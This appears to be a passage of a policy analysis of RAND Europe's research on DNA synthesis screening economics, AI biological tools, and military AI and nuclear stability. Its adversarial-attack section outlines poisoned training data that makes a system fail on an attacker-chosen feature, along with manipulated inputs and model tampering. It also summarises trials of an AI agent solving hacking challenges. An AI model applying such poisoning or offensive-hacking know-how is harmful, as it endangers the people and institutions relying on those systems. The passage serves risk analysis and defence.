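The report is presented as RAND Europe's, but RAND credits CAST with initiating and conducting the research, so it is safest to treat it as joint work. RAND also describes the study both as "independently initiated" and as commissioned by Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity projects. Given its mission, Sentinel Bio would presumably welcome a favourable result, so the study's assumptions are worth checking.

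The team ran a model with more than 200 inputs 1,000 times, drawing different values for the uncertain ones each time. These are the average annual results over ten years:

| Option | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Share of attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million | 1% |
| Condition of EU funding | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million | 6% |
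| Legal requirement | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion | 35% |

For the legal requirement, the model starts with a 1% chance that in 2027 people will cause a pandemic as harmful as COVID-19. The figure draws on a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts put the annual risk at 1.5%. Such a pandemic would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion, mostly in illness and death. At €20 trillion, the expected loss is €200 billion a year.

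Only a small part of that loss would come from DNA orders in the EU, and screening would prevent only some of it. Screening would not stop accidents in laboratories permitted to handle dangerous pathogens, and EU law cannot make every foreign supplier screen. After these deductions, the modelled benefit in 2027 is €2.9 billion, about 1.5% of the expected loss from a large pandemic. The benefit rises as the DNA market grows and averages €4.1 billion a year over the decade, with €1.8 billion from preventing accidents and €2.3 billion from preventing attacks.

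The largest cost, €310 million a year, would be research that scientists abandon, change or move abroad. Suppliers would spend €270 million on screening and researchers €69 million on compliance, while public administration would cost less than €20 million. The net benefit would be about €3.5 billion a year, with roughly €6 in avoided harm for every €1 of cost.

RAND's summary gives an annual net benefit of €4.6 billion, but in the report's detailed results that is the estimate for 2036, the last year shown, and the ten-year average is €3.5 billion. The summary makes the same mistake for the other two options. Correcting it does not change the options' ranking, but officials should use the lower ten-year averages.

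For the legal requirement, 90% of the simulations fell between a net loss of €0.4 billion a year and a net gain of €14 billion. About 7% of simulations produced a loss, usually because the sampled chance of a pandemic was low. According to the report, screening would still pay for itself in 2036 unless the starting chance of a pandemic were below 0.06%, fewer than 20% of those covered complied, or more than 11% of research stopped or left the EU (the team expects 0.6%).

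The report's threshold for how unlikely a pandemic must be before mandatory screening stops being worthwhile looks too low. The benefits rise almost in proportion to the chance of a pandemic, and in 2036 they are 5.6 times the costs, so lowering the starting chance to around 0.15% should eliminate the net benefit. The forecast would still have to be six or seven times too high for that to happen, so the case for mandatory screening holds, but with a smaller margin than the report suggests.

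Other work supports the conclusion, though not all of it independently. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found £3.50 of security benefits for each £1 spent. This is probably the CLTR study whose model Zakaria's team adapted for their own, and Richard Bruns co-wrote both studies. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in the United States in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

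### Is laboratory skill still the main barrier?

Sceptics point out that turning a design into a weapon still takes practical laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. An earlier study by RAND's American researchers supports this view. It found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack.

According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), biological models still struggle with cases unlike their training data, particularly when they predict the effects of viral mutations. Predicting mutations that help a virus escape immunity was one of the abilities that put tools in the index's Red band, so some of those tools may not be good at the dangerous task they were designed for.

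Zakaria argues that difficulty offers little protection once general-purpose AI can plan the work and operate the tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) treats this combination as a main concern, since agents can now use outside software and carry out complex workflows by themselves. In the United States, Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users, and that a lack of laboratory training was a weaker barrier than many assessments assumed.

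The reassuring American study tested models that are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about today's risk. A lack of practical skill probably still stops many people, but nobody has measured how many it will stop as AI agents improve. Screening is worthwhile either way. On the cost-benefit model's figures, the benefit from preventing accidents alone would be almost three times the cost of legally requiring screening, even if no attacker ever succeeded.

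### Would restrictions hold back medicine?

The tools that worry biosecurity researchers are also useful to doctors and drug companies. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that computational protein design and structure prediction won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. NTI's spring review describes AI-designed proteins that bind to their targets about as strongly as antibody drugs. Open release lets small laboratories use and check such tools without a company's permission, so broad restrictions could do real harm.

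The index does not support broad restrictions. Just over half of the tools it scored need no immediate action, and Zakaria first asks for deeper testing of the priority tools. Screening leaves the software open and applies only when somebody orders physical material. For future tools, NTI proposes a middle course called managed access, in which developers check that users are legitimate and give them different levels of access. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* argues that this can reduce misuse while keeping the benefits. Managed access cannot help with the Red tools that are already open.

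Zakaria's team expects that a legal requirement would raise total research and development costs by at most 0.2%, because DNA is usually less than 1% of those budgets. Small firms and laboratories would find compliance harder than large ones, so the team recommends clear rules, a gradual introduction and as little paperwork as possible.

### Can an index keep up?

Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, which suggests that any fixed list will soon be out of date. Somewhat reassuringly, experts consulted by RAND Europe's partners at NTI described early 2026 as a period of refinement rather than fundamental change, but another new generation of tools could make the ratings obsolete.

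In response, RAND plans to replace the fixed list with a continuous service. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, software will eventually search the web for new tools, and a specialised language model will sort them for experts to review. The public will see summaries, while trusted governments will get the detailed assessments. Developers will also have a calculator for estimating the risks of their own models.

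More frequent updates would keep the list current, but it would still miss the danger Moulange describes, because it scores tools one at a time and an agent could combine several that each look harmless. Zakaria acknowledges that fixed categories overlook risks where technologies overlap. The observatory will be much more useful if it also tests what agents can do with the tools in combination.

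## AI in defence and national security: who leads the work and what it argues

RAND Europe's defence researchers study AI that armed forces, infrastructure operators and hackers already use. They argue that Britain and its allies should adopt military AI but also try to stop competition over it from leading to an unintended war. Delay seems riskier than adoption in cyber defence, but the case for caution is strongest where AI could influence a decision about nuclear weapons, because an enemy can deceive AI systems in ways their users may not notice.

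### Who leads the work

James Black was assistant director of the defence and security group when he testified in February 2024 for the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024). By July 2026 he was the group's deputy director and European lead for space. He was first author of a 157-page report on command and control, which RAND credits to RAND Europe's defence group.

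In *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, Black (2025) compared AI to the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet, which eventually changed every part of war. He called the present revolution a "cognitive one", because AI could make decisions faster and better. His critics doubt that faster decisions in a crisis will be better.

Erik Silfversten is also a deputy director and heads the Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies. The centre mainly contributes methods to AI research, and the Frontiers of Technology Hub draws on its expertise when studying technologies whose future is uncertain. Jacob Parakilas works on defence strategy, policy and capabilities. He and Black co-wrote RAND Europe's 2024 study of military AI.

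None of the three holds a post dedicated to defence AI. This has some advantages, because the effect of a military technology depends heavily on the strategy and forces around it. It also means they need colleagues with more technical knowledge, such as Henri van Soest, who co-authored RAND's recent experiments on AI and hacking.

### The 2024 study of military AI

In March 2024 the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) commissioned a short study from RAND Europe on how military AI could affect relations between states. Most earlier research had dealt with individual battles or with civilian AI. RAND Europe published the study, *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, later that year.

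RAND Europe's (2024) framework has two levels. The global level covers the international system, competition between states, and strategic stability, a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or escalate. The national level covers a country's society, economy, defence organisations and military capabilities. RAND Europe then traced the risks and opportunities through every stage from peaceful cooperation to nuclear war and back to peace.

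The effect of a given use of AI can depend on when it happens. A fake video of a defence minister might damage public trust in peacetime, but during a crisis it might convince a rival that mobilisation had begun. According to Biometric Update's *RAND warns of hostile use of AI deepfakes, risks to privacy, democracy*, such manipulation was among the most pressing risks in the study. Democracies find it especially hard to counter because some remedies could restrict privacy or free speech.

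The framework helps officials notice effects they might otherwise miss, but it does not measure them. A scoping study like this cannot show whether deepfakes are more dangerous than, for example, an AI-guided attack on missile launchers.

International controls on nuclear weapons have weakened since 2024. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. That year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without an agreed outcome document.

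Countries have had slightly more success agreeing on AI. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 War on the Rocks described this agreement as part of "modest progress". Perry World House thinks the overlap of AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for cooperation than other parts of either field. The EU has done less, since its AI Act excludes military uses. The European Parliament wants regulation and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

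### Adversarial attacks on AI

In 2026 RAND Europe carried out a series of linked studies for the FCDO's Strategic Stability Programme. According to the FCDO's *Strategic Stability Programme Guidance*, the programme exists because more states have larger and more varied nuclear arsenals, disruptive technologies are spreading quickly, and arms control has not kept pace. The programme prioritises the Euro-Atlantic, including the Arctic, and the Indo-Pacific, according to the FCDO's *Strategic Stability Programme* (2026).

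One of the studies, which RAND Europe listed in September 2026, is about adversarial AI attacks. These are deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail. There are several ways to do it:

- **Manipulated inputs.** Image-recognition software relies on statistical patterns, so markings that a person would ignore can make it mistake a lorry for a missile launcher.
- **Poisoned training data.** An attacker slips false examples into the data from which a system learns. The system may then pass ordinary tests and fail only when it meets a feature the attacker has chosen.
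- **Hacking.** An attacker breaks into the computers and changes the model itself or the information it receives.

RAND researchers in the United States reported in 2018 that many experts feared such methods could subvert even a very capable AI. An attack can be much more dangerous than an ordinary fault. Faults usually occur at random, so a second sensor will often expose an error in the first, but an attacker can wait for a crisis and try to deceive both at once.

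### From a deceived machine to nuclear escalation

Other researchers have described several ways such a failure could lead to escalation. The simplest begins with false information. For example, poisoned data could make a system report with high confidence that a rival is preparing to launch missiles, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may not find the error in time. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that military AI can shorten the time leaders have to decide, even when it is not part of a nuclear weapon system. The AI's recommendations can also push leaders towards action, because leaders cannot see how the system reached them.

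A second danger is that a country could lose its ability to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side knows that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how widespread sensors, AI that processes intelligence and precise conventional missiles could together threaten mobile nuclear launchers. A country that fears losing its launchers has a reason to use them early, and could do so even if the threat were imaginary. RAND's American researchers made this point when they listed the perceived potential of AI among the things that affect deterrence.

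Adversarial attacks on AI could improve stability. If a country can fool the AI an adversary uses to find its launchers, it has less reason to fear a first strike. But if it discovers that somebody has tampered with its own warning system, it may conclude that an attack is imminent. The effect on stability therefore depends on which systems are targeted and whether the victim finds out during a crisis.

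Leaders may also stop trusting accurate information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) used interviews, panel discussions and a table-top exercise to study AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. It found that poisoned data could cause paralysis or unintended escalation. Once people know that data might be false, an attacker can benefit from their doubts without deceiving the system again.

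RAND Europe recommends making adversarial attacks less likely and limiting the damage when they succeed. Armed forces could make attacks less likely by protecting their training data and testing systems against simulated attackers, and governments could agree with rivals not to tamper with certain systems. Independent sources of warning, equipment that works without AI and enough time for people to check an alarm would limit the damage.

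Limiting the damage is a more dependable aim than preventing it, because nobody can test a system against every possible attack, and a promise not to interfere with a rival's software is very hard to verify. A government can install an independent warning system without anyone else's agreement.

The Atlantic Council argued in March 2026 that the vulnerabilities of military AI are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, although the consequences grow as NATO comes to depend on it. It also argued that using AI offensively does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto argue in *Deterring or Spiralling?* that people often exaggerate the general danger from new technologies, but that the specific threats to retaliatory forces are real. These positions are compatible with RAND Europe's. Armed forces already know a good deal about defending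 computers, but adversarial AI adds to what they have to protect.

### Command systems that serve two purposes

RAND Europe says another study for the FCDO examines how developments in non-nuclear command and control, and in ways of disrupting it, may affect strategic stability. Command and control covers the people, networks and procedures through which commanders understand a battle and direct their forces. AI is relevant because it can process sensor data, suggest targets and compare plans.

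Nuclear and conventional systems are often connected. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many other military networks feed into them or could. The boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states. An attacker might disable an AI system to win a conventional battle, while the victim believes it is losing its ability to command nuclear forces.

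For that reason, a rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons solves only part of the problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a launch, partly because AI can still be deceived and there is little relevant training data. It argues that the greater danger is that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines will lead people to choose war. A human can have full control of the final order and still base it on what a compromised system reports.

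RAND Europe has also studied how conventional operations by NATO and Russia could unintentionally cause nuclear escalation, particularly in the High North, the Baltics, Kaliningrad and the Black Sea. The work identifies places where conventional forces operate close to nuclear ones and where a false warning could do the most harm, though it is not mainly about AI.

### Infrastructure and supply chains

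Civilian systems can also become weak points. RAND Europe is working with the UK AI Security Institute on a practical framework for monitoring how AI adoption affects the resilience of critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water, transport and communications.

Monitoring matters because individual operators cannot see the whole risk. Ten electricity companies might each sensibly buy the same AI forecasting service. If that service failed, all ten could make the same mistake at once, even though each had a backup for its own equipment. A regulator could detect this danger only by finding out from every company which models it uses and for what. Companies may resist because reporting costs money and a central list of weaknesses would be valuable to a hostile state.

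In September 2026 RAND Europe reported a similar problem in supply chains, where AI is spreading quickly. Companies have hidden dependencies, and it is often unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. A manufacturer may not know that its shipping company relies on a particular AI model, or whether its insurance covers that model's errors. RAND Europe wants companies, insurers and regulators to manage these risks together. Insurers could be especially useful because they can make cover conditional on a company disclosing its dependencies, but they will find it difficult to price a failure that affects thousands of customers at once.

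A monitoring framework would at least help governments find out which essential services could suddenly lose access to an AI model, as foreign users of Anthropic's most advanced models did in June 2026.

### AI agents and hackers

The best evidence that defenders must act quickly comes from two RAND experiments on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the first, a randomised trial run for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges and allowed half of them to use AI chatbots.

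Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the attacks. On the easiest attack, it increased the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can operate a computer, using two of Anthropic's models. Their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. By April 2026 the agent could solve each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

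The reversal does not show that any novice can now break into a well-defended network, because nobody was defending the target systems and the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting new novices. Sperisen and colleagues also note that AI may help defenders, and they recommend that future tests include people actively protecting the systems. Even so, the results give organisations a good reason to fix known weaknesses quickly.

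RAND published both reports in its general research series. The Frontiers of Technology Hub lists the June report on agents among its recent publications, which suggests that RAND Europe produced at least part of it.

RAND Europe has also helped governments rehearse for such attacks. It ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated crisis involving AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises.

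### Is it more dangerous to move slowly or quickly?

Supporters of faster adoption fear that a country with slower armed forces will be easier to defeat and therefore less able to deter an attack. Waiting may not lead to more careful use, because a country that neglects AI in peacetime may have to introduce it in a hurry once war begins. The Council on Geostrategy's *Technology's integration in the British Armed Forces* (2026) says that deep cultural resistance to change and a shortage of qualified staff are holding Britain back. This is good evidence that adoption is slow, but it does not show how much military advantage Britain loses as a result.

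Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders learn through practice to grasp a confused situation quickly, and that they will lose this ability if they habitually defer to AI. They also fear that armed forces using the same models will share the same blind spots, so that several officers could agree with one another and still all be repeating one model's mistake.

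Their argument is mainly theoretical, and an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology found almost the reverse: participants tended to discount the AI tools' output. But the exercise took place in 2023, when the tools were much less capable, and people often trust a machine more after it has been right many times. Too much trust and too little are both plausible dangers, so officers need practice with a system's failures as well as its successes to know when to trust it.

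Training is therefore a good place to adopt AI quickly. The Council on Geostrategy suggests using it to create changing combat scenarios, imitate enemy tactics and assess commanders. Mistakes in an exercise do little harm, and the practice could strengthen the judgement that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want to protect.

RAND Europe takes a position between the two sides. Black's chapter *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) concludes that strategic stability requires both responsible adoption and efforts to reduce the risks of international competition through a mix of hard and soft power. This is sensible, but it leaves open the most difficult choice, which is whether a government should wait for the results of thorough testing when a rival may not.

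How quickly armed forces adopt AI should depend on what happens if it is wrong. They can adopt it quickly for training, maintenance and cyber defence, where they can usually correct mistakes. They should move much more slowly with systems that could affect a nuclear decision, including conventional systems that share sensors or networks with nuclear forces. To apply that rule, governments first need to know how their systems connect. They also need to agree on terms. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states still have no shared definition of "human control".

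### What remains secret

The government published the 2024 study it had commissioned, so anyone can examine the study's framework. But outsiders do not know many of the facts needed to apply it, such as how often British military AI fails when a skilled attacker targets it, which networks connect to nuclear command, or how much time a false warning would leave for checks. Publishing those details would help an enemy, so there are good reasons to keep them secret.

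The same secrecy makes it hard to judge whether ministries are adopting AI too slowly or too quickly. A department may reject a warning because classified tests show the problem is minor, or because fixing it would delay a favoured programme, and the public cannot tell which. Parliamentary committees or independent reviewers with security clearance could check which reason applied without publishing the tests.
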